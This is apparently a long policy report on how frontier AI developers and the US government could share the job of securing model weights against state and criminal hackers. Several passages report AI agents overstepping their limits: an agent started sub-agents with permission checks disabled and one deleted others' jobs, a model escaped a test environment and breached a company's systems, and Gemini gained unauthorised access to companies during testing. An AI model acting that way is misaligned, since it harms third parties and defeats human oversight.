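In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other people's jobs, which is how the company discovered the incident. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all work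 on sensitive clusters.

That matters for reaching SL3, which includes protection against insiders, because a company can't detect a disloyal employee from activity it doesn't record. Anthropic's plan to log and search all critical AI development would address this, but the company ties it to models that can automate research, and describes such goals as public targets instead of hard commitments.

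OpenAI has had lapses too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. The New York Times reported the following year that OpenAI had told its staff but not the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. In effect, the company made its own attribution and used it to decide that the government didn't need to know. If Colonial Pipeline had reasoned this way, the FBI could not have started work on that case as quickly.

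### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters summarised the article in a story that The Jerusalem Post published as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters said it could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to the news agency.

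Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well the two developers protect themselves, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what protection against a state like China requires. Anne Neuberger, the official who had counted Salt Typhoon's victims, also thought the companies could do much more.

Accounts of the article differ slightly. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that the assessments placed both companies below SL3, which is closer to Rosen's view than to the wording in Reuters. The difference matters in practice because a company below SL3 still has work to do that nobody would assign to the government, while the remaining problem for a company at SL3 is mostly states.

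Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair criticism of the method, because many of the measures that separate SL3 from SL2 concern who can reach the weights and through what software, which outsiders can't see. But it does not show that the ratings are too low, since outsiders miss hidden weaknesses as well as hidden strengths. The unlogged employee, for example, would not have appeared in any review based on public documents. Anthropic could settle the matter by giving RAND or another trusted reviewer access to its systems and publishing the resulting level without the details.

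### How much the evidence is worth

Outside raters have incomplete information, as Anthropic pointed out. Another limitation is that RAND applied a scale it had written itself. *Closing the AI Security Gap* and other sources also put frontier developers at roughly SL3, but they may rely on the same public material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Anonymous sources may know more, but readers can't judge what they saw or why they spoke. The sources might be reviewers who made a careful assessment, people who want the government to regulate the companies, or former employees with a grievance. The reports also give no rating for Google DeepMind.

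Anthropic had access to everything and wrote under its own name. Companies seldom exaggerate their own weaknesses, so its admission is more credible than praise would have been. But the admission also partly serves the company's interest. Saying that nobody can yet stop the best state hackers supports Anthropic's argument that one developer acting alone cannot do what is needed, and it makes an ordinary level of protection look acceptable. Anthropic's claim about every other frontier developer is weaker than its claim about itself, because it presumably doesn't have access to its competitors' systems either.

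These sources have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement on the main point more convincing. A badly informed outsider might rate a company too low, and an anonymous source might be biased against it, but neither would explain why the company's own experts reached the same conclusion. It is therefore reasonably safe to say that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can reliably keep out a leading state's best hackers. Whether they fully meet SL3 is still disputed, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle it.

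The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that no theft of weights had been confirmed. This is limited evidence of good security, because developers do not have to report thefts and cannot be relied on to detect them.

Poor protection against states extends beyond AI companies. On the day of the Financial Times article, the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-driven tool to get into several federal agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Reuters could not verify that report either, and China has historically denied such accusations. If the report is right, government help alone would not make a developer's weights safe, because agencies with far more experience of state attackers can't always keep them out. SL4 would also look like a demanding standard for a company that is a few years old.

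Developers are gaining some of the government's expertise by hiring its intelligence officers. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from the intelligence agencies, and OpenAI is reportedly hiring from the CIA. The head of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about foreign threats, said that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. A former intelligence officer can help a company recognise an attempt to recruit its staff. But officers lose access to secret files when they resign, and their departure worsens the government's shortage of specialists.

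### Distillation and the advisory of September 2026

A competitor can obtain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about it. With the advisory, the government supplied two public goods, warning and attribution.

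Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas distillation produces an imitation trained on a sample of the model's answers. The imitation usually falls short of the original and still costs money to train. The copier also has to query the model repeatedly, which gives the developer time to spot suspicious accounts and close them.

Anthropic counts an attempt as successful only if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more exchanges and its model improves at coding, cyberattacks or biology. To make this harder, the company hides part of the model's reasoning, which is what copiers most want. Customers see a summary of the reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases the remarks Claude makes between the steps of a task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on the altered exchanges. These models gained clearly less in coding and cyber skills than models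 trained on the originals, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time of the August report, the defences protected only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust".

Companies can contribute more to attribution when a model is copied than after most intrusions, because the copier is a customer who leaves records of accounts, payments and questions. In its threat report of 10 September, Anthropic accused Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. A competitor's accusation is more open to doubt than a finding by government agencies, although the agencies also have an interest in the contest with China. Moonshot and DeepSeek are companies, so neither an accusation nor a finding of copying would make them state attackers without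 evidence that the Chinese government had directed them.

The advisory is a modest example of how government agencies and developers can divide the work. The agencies can compare reports from several developers and add secret intelligence, while only the developer can close an account or change what its model reveals. No agency has to enter a company's network, and the company doesn't have to act abroad. The work of protecting weights is harder to divide this way because most of it happens inside the developer's own systems. Preventing distillation could even add to that work, because a state that can no longer learn enough from a model's answers has more reason to try to steal the weights.

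## Expert studies of what AI developers need from government

In the distillation advisory, government agencies warned developers about copying, and developers could act on the warning themselves. Protecting model weights from a capable state takes much more government help, according to *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 paper by Gekker and other researchers at RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organisations. The researchers asked experts which projects would do most for AI security, and estimated how long developers would need to reach RAND's higher security levels.

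### How the experts chose their priorities

The researchers invited 30 people to a first round of interviews. Five accepted, and the researchers used these interviews to list 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, then attended a workshop where they added their own ideas and scored the projects for importance. Seven more experts, out of about 20 invited, estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers looked for existing work on it. A project scored well on cost-effectiveness if the experts thought it was important and fairly easy, and few people were already working on it.

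The top ten for importance and the top ten for cost-effectiveness share two entries, so there are 18 priorities in all. Four of them depend most on the government.

| Priority | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 1st | Not in the top ten | Decide on responses and signal them to other states |
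| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2nd | 6th | Pass on warnings and receive reports |
| Public-private partnerships | 6th | Not in the top ten | Provide money, secure sites and expert testers |
| Stronger background checks | Not in the top ten | 10th | Investigate staff with access to sensitive systems |

The other seven entries in the top ten for importance are mostly technical, such as hardware that protects weights while a model is running, and limits on what AI agents may do. Developers and security firms could do that work without government powers. So the ranking supports the claim that developers need the government for some important things, but it doesn't show that the government should do most of the work.

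Only 14 people gave scores, and one of them changing their mind could swap neighbouring places, so the difference between sixth and seventh means little.

The organisers also recruited through their professional networks, which probably favoured people who already thought AI security urgent.

Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which tests and audits security for AI developers and governments, and two of them own part of it. Irregular helped design the interviews and workshop, and could win business if the field adopted the recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and partnerships. A fourth researcher co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for supervising AI agents, the subject of another chapter. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the method favoured these companies.

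The conflict of interest hardly affects the top entry, since Irregular doesn't sell deterrence. It matters more for the runner-up on cost-effectiveness, a set of specifications for rigorous security testing, and for the argument that developers need public money. The workshop kept its participants anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the seven from industry worked for developers that might receive it.

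### One year, three years, five years

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, using private investment. They think SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. These figures come from the chapter on partnerships, which relies on its writers' own expertise and gives no calculation or starting date. The workshop didn't vote on them. RAND also made the ratings reported in December 2026, so the estimates and the ratings are not independent evidence.

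Those ratings put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. They don't contradict the estimate if the year began in July 2026, because the companies would still have until mid-2027. But RAND defined SL3 in 2024, so if a year's work is enough, developers could have finished before the new paper came out. Perhaps they gave it too little priority, or perhaps the work is harder than the estimate suggests, because developers keep adding data centres and criminals keep getting better tools.

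The estimates also narrow the claim that defence against states is the government's job. A company at SL4 should be able to stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, though not the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and Gekker and colleagues think companies can reach SL4 with private money. The main obstacle to SL4 is that companies may be unwilling to pay for it, because it slows down research and much of the benefit goes to outsiders. SL5 is different because companies are unable to do part of what it requires.

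A five-year programme that began in July 2026 would finish in mid-2031 at the earliest. Until then, a developer that builds a model a leading state badly wants will have to guard it with security weaker than SL5.

### What a government could add

SL5 calls for computing sites cut off from outside networks and for counterintelligence (finding and stopping foreign spies). Gekker and colleagues argue that companies can't provide either on their own. They are right about counterintelligence, because a company can't lawfully tap a suspected spy's phone. Their argument is less convincing for isolated sites, because a developer can disconnect a data centre and hire guards, although it can't give the building the legal protection of a classified facility.

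They suggest the Department of Energy as a partner because its laboratories already guard nuclear material and secret data. Early partnerships there have focused on using AI for science. Government hackers could also attack a developer's systems with its agreement and report what they found. This would help test SL5 defences against secret techniques, though the agencies would have to give useful advice without revealing those techniques.

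Another of their reasons is that each extra layer of security costs more, while the benefits spread far beyond the company that pays. This supports subsidies or binding rules, as it does for other measures that companies will not pay for. Gekker and colleagues add that companies should not bear disproportionate costs for measures that mainly protect national security. In practice, these measures would be hard to separate from those that protect a company's own investment, and a developer would have a strong incentive to get the government to pay for as much as possible.

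Partnerships of this kind need a long commitment. Earlier ones often had contracts lasting more than 20 years, according to RAND research that the paper cites. Even a five-year programme would span at least one presidential election, and priorities can change greatly after an election, as the national cyber strategies of 2023 and 2026 show.

### The deterrence proposal

Gekker and colleagues want the United States to decide in advance how it would respond to attacks on AI developers. They argue that a foreign government may now reasonably expect to steal a model with few consequences, because the United States has made no clear commitment to respond. If officials improvised a response afterwards, as they did when Sony was attacked, they would risk escalation without having deterred the attack.

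Under the proposal, officials would match the response to the offence. Stealing weights, sabotaging a data centre, tampering with a supplier's equipment and coercing an employee might each bring a different level of sanctions or diplomatic penalties. The detailed policy would be mostly classified. The public version would be shorter and vaguer, because a precise list could show an attacker how far it can go before the penalty rises, and would limit officials' options in a case that fits none of the categories.

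If a government publicly names AI companies as assets it will defend, other states could conclude that the companies' models are both valuable and vulnerable. Foreign spies would probably learn little new about OpenAI or Anthropic this way, but the risk could be greater for an obscure supplier or an unmarked data centre.

The penalty needed to deter a theft depends on the chance of catching the thief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen model is worth $10 billion to a state, and that the United States has a one in four chance of detecting the theft and identifying the state. The penalty must then cost that state more than $40 billion for the expected loss to exceed the gain. If the chance rises to one in two, the penalty must cost more than $20 billion, which is still far larger than the sanctions that followed the Sony attack.

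Deterrence therefore depends on monitoring inside the company, because a theft that nobody notices goes unpunished. Gekker and colleagues focus on attribution, the next step. They think the US government can usually identify the attacker but finds it harder to publish convincing proof. They also report that no office is responsible for extending deterrence to AI, so the White House would need the State Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and others to agree.

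### Background checks and warnings

An ordinary employer checks a job applicant's criminal record and past jobs. A government investigation for a security clearance also covers debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and lying to the investigators can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs or using only parts of the clearance process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence. The narrower check would give developers the information they most lack. Full clearances would also let staff read classified warnings.

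The paper acknowledges that strict vetting could slow research and put off talented people. Nationality is a particular difficulty. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newest models. Anthropic complied by suspending access for all customers, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

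For warnings that don't require a clearance, Gekker and colleagues favour a dedicated organisation like those in banking and energy, where competitors and officials exchange reports of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already does some of this for a few leading developers. A dedicated organisation would need legal protection, partly because companies worry that sharing could break competition law. Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill in July 2026 that would strengthen such sharing and set up voluntary incident reporting modelled on aviation's (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026).

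### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health-care security

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) is based partly on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It also examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for nuclear, chemical and health-care organisations. In each system, the overseers had acted because they believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate security.

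The study found that a system needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or the loss of benefits for companies that fall short. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps remained. The researchers also advised matching the rules to each company's risk and resources, and consulting the companies.

Congress let the federal chemical-security programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, leaving it unable to enforce its rules. Health-care rules on electronic records let an organisation take account of its size and costs, so a small clinic needn't match a large hospital's safeguards. Nuclear plants must be able to repel a defined level of armed attack, and inspectors test their guards with mock assaults. But federal rules explicitly exempt the operator from designing the plant to withstand attacks by an enemy of the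 United States, including a foreign government.

Mitch and colleagues then compared four approaches for AI developers. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Approach | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department inspects and penalises developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
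| Approval for federal use | Developers must meet standards to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and publishes who meets them | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Companies choose their own practices and get some government help | Low | Low | Low |

Only the mandatory system is likely to require protection against states, because developers could leave the others if the requirements became too expensive. It would also cost the industry the most. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could hold back innovation, keep small firms out of the market and make American companies less competitive with foreign rivals.

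The concern about small firms is reasonable when their models pose little danger. But it is a poor reason to exempt a small company with a very capable model, since a thief could do as much harm with that model as with a larger developer's. If the company can't afford the protection, a subsidy would be a better solution than an exemption.

These systems are better evidence about how to get companies to do what they can than about how to stop the most capable states. Mitch and colleagues conclude that strict government rules may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter measures may be enough if the risk is smaller.

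### Spying on AI companies

Counterintelligence is the clearest case of help that only a government can give, but former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that American agencies were giving AI companies too little of it. The hearing was part of a year-long review of how threats had changed since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

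H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, thought that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that the range of targets had widened to include private companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that the White House had told agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology.

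The witnesses offered judgements, and the news account gives no figures for how many officers work on AI companies or how many cases those officers have opened. Still, the witnesses had served presidents of both parties and agreed on the main point.

In testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith of the Hudson Institute think tank used the case of a Google engineer to make a similar argument. In January 2026 a jury convicted the engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets after he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information. Feith asked what Google and the government had changed as a result. He proposed an agreement in which agencies supply classified warnings, vetting and investigators, while developers meet serious standards for controlling access and watching for intruders.

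He also pointed out that the government has no systematic way to notice when a start-up's technology becomes important enough for foreign spies to want it. Too often, agencies find out because the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer have this problem, but a new developer might.

### Breaches of the government's own systems

All these proposals rely on the government being good at security, but its record gives reason for doubt. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which kept background-check files on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. The files listed debts and foreign contacts, the same kind of information that AI researchers would hand over under the vetting proposal. A spy who obtained files on developers' staff would learn who had access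 to the weights and who might be open to bribery or blackmail.

The SolarWinds operation showed that agencies with access to secret intelligence could miss intruders in the government's own networks. Russian hackers got into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, by the White House's count, and a private security firm discovered them.

On 11 June 2026 Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Warner was speaking at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on AI and the economy, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), where none of the four witnesses represented an intelligence agency. He was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, so a dramatic example helped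 his case.

*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) later reported a more cautious account from an unnamed official. Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the systems together, and the model had found some flaws within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. The Economist's Shashank Joshi, whose article spread Warner's remark, also warned against taking it literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

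The test is therefore weak evidence that a foreign state could easily get into classified networks, but better evidence that those networks contained flaws their owners hadn't found. This means that moving a developer's weights to a government site would not automatically bring them to SL5. But the agencies went looking for the flaws, as a careful defender should, and a small isolated site built to protect a few files might be easier to defend than a large network used by thousands of officials.

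### Powers and skills

The breaches of government systems are evidence about how well the government protects computers and records, which private specialists can also do, but they are little evidence about whether it can impose sanctions or investigate foreign agents. Most of the proposals involve both kinds of help, so the two are easy to confuse.

| Help for a developer | Power that the government has | Skill or capacity that it may lack |
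|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence | Watching and investigating foreign agents | Enough officers who understand AI companies |
| Background checks | Searching intelligence records | Keeping the results secret |
| Secure sites | Giving a site the legal protection of a classified facility | Running AI data centres at the speed developers need |
| Classified warnings | Intercepting foreign communications | Delivering usable warnings in time |
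| Security testing | Using secret attack techniques | Keeping specialists who could earn more elsewhere |
| Deterrence | Imposing sanctions and bringing charges | Detecting a theft inside a company |

A government can hire or borrow the skills it lacks, but a company can't buy a government's powers. The Mythos test combined the agencies' authority to examine classified systems with a model supplied by Anthropic. Private specialists with clearances could similarly do much of the other technical work.

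Staffing is a more immediate limit. Most of the staff CISA has lost since January 2025 were senior career officials, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark Warner. In late June 2026 the Trump administration pledged to rehire 600 people, which Warner welcomed in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Secretary Mullin’s Pledge* (2026). New recruits may take years to gain the experience of those who left.

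Developers must also be willing to give officials access. Anthropic was helping intelligence agencies test their systems in the same period that the administration restricted its models, which the company thought unwarranted. A developer that shows its weaknesses to one part of the government may fear that another part will use them against it. Gekker and colleagues want partnerships to have clear lines of authority and independent audits, possibly under a joint board of officials and companies, so that neither side can dominate.

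## Where the line could fall for frontier AI developers

Developers and the government could divide responsibility for protecting model weights by attacker, by function or by asset. Dividing it by attacker makes companies responsible for stopping criminals and the government for stopping states. Dividing it by function gives each job in defence to whoever has the powers and skills for it, no matter who is attacking. Dividing it by asset gives the government a larger role when the model is more dangerous. A company with an ordinary chatbot would then protect itself, while one whose model could help build weapons would get more help and supervision.

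### The attacker is often unknown

Responsibility would be hard to divide by type of attacker, because a company has to build its defences before anyone attacks, and in the first hours of an intrusion it usually can't tell a state from a criminal. The FBI took 25 days to name North Korea in the Sony case. If responsibility had depended on who the intruder was, nobody would have known during those days whose job it was to respond. A careless company would also have reason to hope the intruder was a state, because the government would then take the blame. Still, the division is easy to understand and seems fair, since a company doesn't choose its country's enemies.

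Supporters can repair the rule by basing it on the strength of the attack instead of the attacker's identity. A company would need defences that stop any criminal, which is roughly SL3, and the government would deal with anything stronger. Companies would know their duty in advance, much as American nuclear operators know what level of armed attack their guards must repel. But this works only while criminals remain much weaker than states, and AI is narrowing that gap.

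### A hardened network for $168

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, provides the clearest evidence. It describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute first reported a model completing its attack on a small, weakly defended network as recently as April.

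Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it somewhat resembles an AI developer. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

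The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI responded to intrusions, so the models had less need to hide. The institute had turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and a router setup error gave the models a better starting position than it intended. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. But the institute thought a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

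The institute also tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. A criminal who rents a model from OpenAI has to get past those safeguards, but someone who has stolen the weights can remove them. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) described how his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, a model with public weights, for a few hundred dollars. A theft of weights could therefore let many more people hack cheaply.

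Another test found a limit to what the models can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* set tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on hard challenges 39% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. States can also bribe employees and tamper with equipment, which nobody can do with $168 of computing alone.

Even so, the price of skilled hacking has fallen sharply. At $168 a run, a gang with an unrestricted copy of the model could attack a thousand such networks for about $168,000, a third of what RAND's criminal might pay for one way into a web browser. Attackers already use AI in real attacks. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FBI warned of a Chinese tool that automates much of the work of an intrusion and had been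 used in dozens of attacks.

A line based on the type of attacker would have to move as a result, and it isn't obvious in which direction. If companies must keep stopping all criminals, their duty grows whenever criminals get better tools, and could eventually reach SL4. If their duty stays at the 2024 level of SL3, the government will have to start defending them against ordinary criminal gangs.

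Some recent attacks were carried out by AI models rather than by criminals or states. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an American non-profit, published a letter to the president about a July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ARI, 2026). An AI model had broken out of a test environment without human direction and breached a company's secure systems. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to three real companies during testing (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026, *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*). Dividing responsibility according to whether the attacker is a criminal or a state doesn't cover such cases. The developer running the test is the obvious candidate for responsibility, since it could have prevented the harm most easily.

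### What function and asset leave open

Dividing responsibility by function avoids these problems, because whoever the attacker is, the company updates its software and the government imposes sanctions. Congress has leaned towards this approach. In a joint report on Chinese AI models in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended sharing threat information, strengthening defences and penalising those who illicitly copy American models. Only a government can impose penalties such as sanctions, but companies have to strengthen many of the defences themselves.

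But deciding who should defend a developer's network leaves open how strong the defense must be and who should pay for it. A developer can accept responsibility for its own network and still put only basic security in place.

Drawing the line by asset helps determine how much protection to require, but it is difficult to measure a model's danger early enough. A spy can copy a finished model's weights before the developer completes its tests of what the model can do, so the developer has to choose its protections based on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

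Lawmakers have therefore looked for simpler measures. A 2025 Senate bill would cover any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. A model's danger also depends on what else is available, since guarding it does much less to protect the public once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

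The line can depend on both function and asset. The function determines who does each job, and the danger of the model determines how demanding that job is. Most of the proposals for AI developers combine the two in some way, but they differ on how much to require of companies and how much the government should pay.

### Binding duties on companies

Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, told Mehta that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The argument for requirements is that a company won't buy expensive security that mainly protects others. A rule for every developer would also stop a careful company from losing ground to careless domestic rivals. Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, thought that companies' own incentives might take them to SL3, and a few to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of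 an AI company's budget, though he said the figure was not well calibrated.

The main objection is that strict security slows research. A rule slows all American developers but not their Chinese competitors. Representative Pat Harrigan put the American lead at six to twelve months (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). If new rules made American research 10% slower, developers would lose a little over a month of progress each year, so even a six-month lead would last five years. If the rules made research 50% slower, that lead would last only one year.

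A theft could also wipe out much of the lead overnight, so moderate security measures are easy to justify on competitive grounds if they make theft much less likely. Measures that halve the speed of research are harder to justify, unless the model is so dangerous that keeping it from a thief matters more than staying ahead.

Binding duties could also treat developers unequally. A House draft from June 2026 covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That would spare small companies the expense, but it would also exempt a start-up with a very capable model and few customers. Cilluffo and Sellers argue that requirements should depend on a model's risk, whatever its origin. They were writing mainly about losing control of AI, but the principle also suits the security of model weights. A small company that can't afford the protection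 could receive a subsidy.

Foreign developers are harder to include. The United States can set conditions for companies that sell there, but its inspectors can't easily visit a data centre in China. Many Chinese developers also publish their weights, so they have no secret weights to guard. American companies would carry most of the burden, partly because they hold most of the weights a state would want to steal.

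### Critical-infrastructure status

In August 2026, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposed that the government add AI to its 16 critical infrastructure sectors (reported in Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The new sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centres and specialised chips, and CISA would lead the work on cyber threats. Their best argument is that so many industries now depend on a handful of models that one attack could disrupt several sectors at once.

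Companies in these sectors can get incident response, security software and threat intelligence tailored to them, often for free. Designation could also bring developers under the 2022 reporting law once its final rule takes effect. Designation would not by itself require any developer to reach SL4.

Critics can fairly ask why taxpayers should fund free services for companies that spend billions on computing. The objection is stronger for specialists' time, which is scarce, than for warnings, which cost little to share with one more company. The government could charge rich developers for specialists' time and give them warnings for free, provided they already had basic security, a condition that would also limit moral hazard.

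A developer could decline the services, just as Colonial Pipeline never asked for technical help with its network. This need not be a problem if the developer hires equally good private experts, but it is one if refusing help leaves a dangerous model exposed. Australia's government can intervene without a company's consent as a last resort, although the law may not cover AI developers. A less intrusive option is to require developers to meet a set level of security and let them decide whether to accept help in reaching it.

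Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a turf war over which agency would lead. Maksimov favours CISA because it already manages eight sectors and can coordinate across departments. But the Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in the Trump administration's work on AI, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs a White House task force on it. A developer that discovered an intruder might not know who to call, a problem that troubled officials before 2016.

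### Military-grade protection

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Arnold compares the leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities and proposes dividing AI models into three tiers by risk. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety information and keep their most sensitive assets, such as weights, secret. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centres, vet the staff, and treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

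This is the clearest example of a line by asset. Arnold argues that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months, so the government can't wait until the danger is certain. He describes security spending as a "strategic co-investment" by the government. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) similarly calls the security of frontier developers a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

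Co-investment makes the objection about subsidies more serious, because the sums would be much larger than the cost of a few CISA services. In the earlier example with invented numbers, one company would need a subsidy of at least $0.7 billion a year to choose to buy advanced security. A government that paid this much could reasonably demand something in return, such as a share in the company or the right to use the secure facilities.

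The larger worry is state control, because a government that decides who may work on a model and who may know how it works has considerable power over the company that made it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that treating access to models as a national security matter can lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. For example, an ally could lose access to a model its own companies rely on, or a favoured developer could use its closeness to officials to keep rivals out.

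American law would put some limits on such control. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the constitutional right to free speech probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They think that classifying AI research would be a classic case of the government blocking speech in advance, and that any agency would need authority from Congress. The Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear secrets, offers a precedent. If they are right, Arnold's plan has a stronger legal basis for guarding weights than for keeping research methods secret.

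### Protecting the weights and little else

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, supports strong protection for weights but doubts that developers can protect everything else as well and stay competitive. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he argues that no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, so none could accept a measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a rival. He thinks it would be unworkable to require security clearances for everyone at a frontier developer, because so many important employees are not American citizens.

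Like RAND, Brundage thinks weights are easier to guard than research ideas. Even most researchers can work by sending a model questions and receiving answers, without handling the weights. He proposes strict limits on what can pass through a data centre's cables, physical security for the building, and approval by several people for any transfer of weights out of it. A company could make these controls stricter for a more sensitive model, though that would be less convenient.

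This is a persuasive reply to the claim that security must cripple research, but it leaves some gaps, because a state that learns a developer's best ideas can train a similar model if it has enough chips. Brundage accepts this and thinks some secrets are worth protecting for a time.

He also suggests that governments would do better to fund research into chips that protect weights while a model is running, and to publish well-tested software for giving staff safe access, than to pay each developer's bills. Small developers would benefit along with rich ones. But public funding can't make a company adopt the chips or software, so the proposal works best alongside a binding standard.

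### The administration's voluntary approach

The Trump administration has generally preferred agreements with developers over new rules. In its national strategy of March 2026, it warned against costly checklists. By May, every major American developer had joined a voluntary scheme in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The president signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June, and R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes the approach as voluntary.

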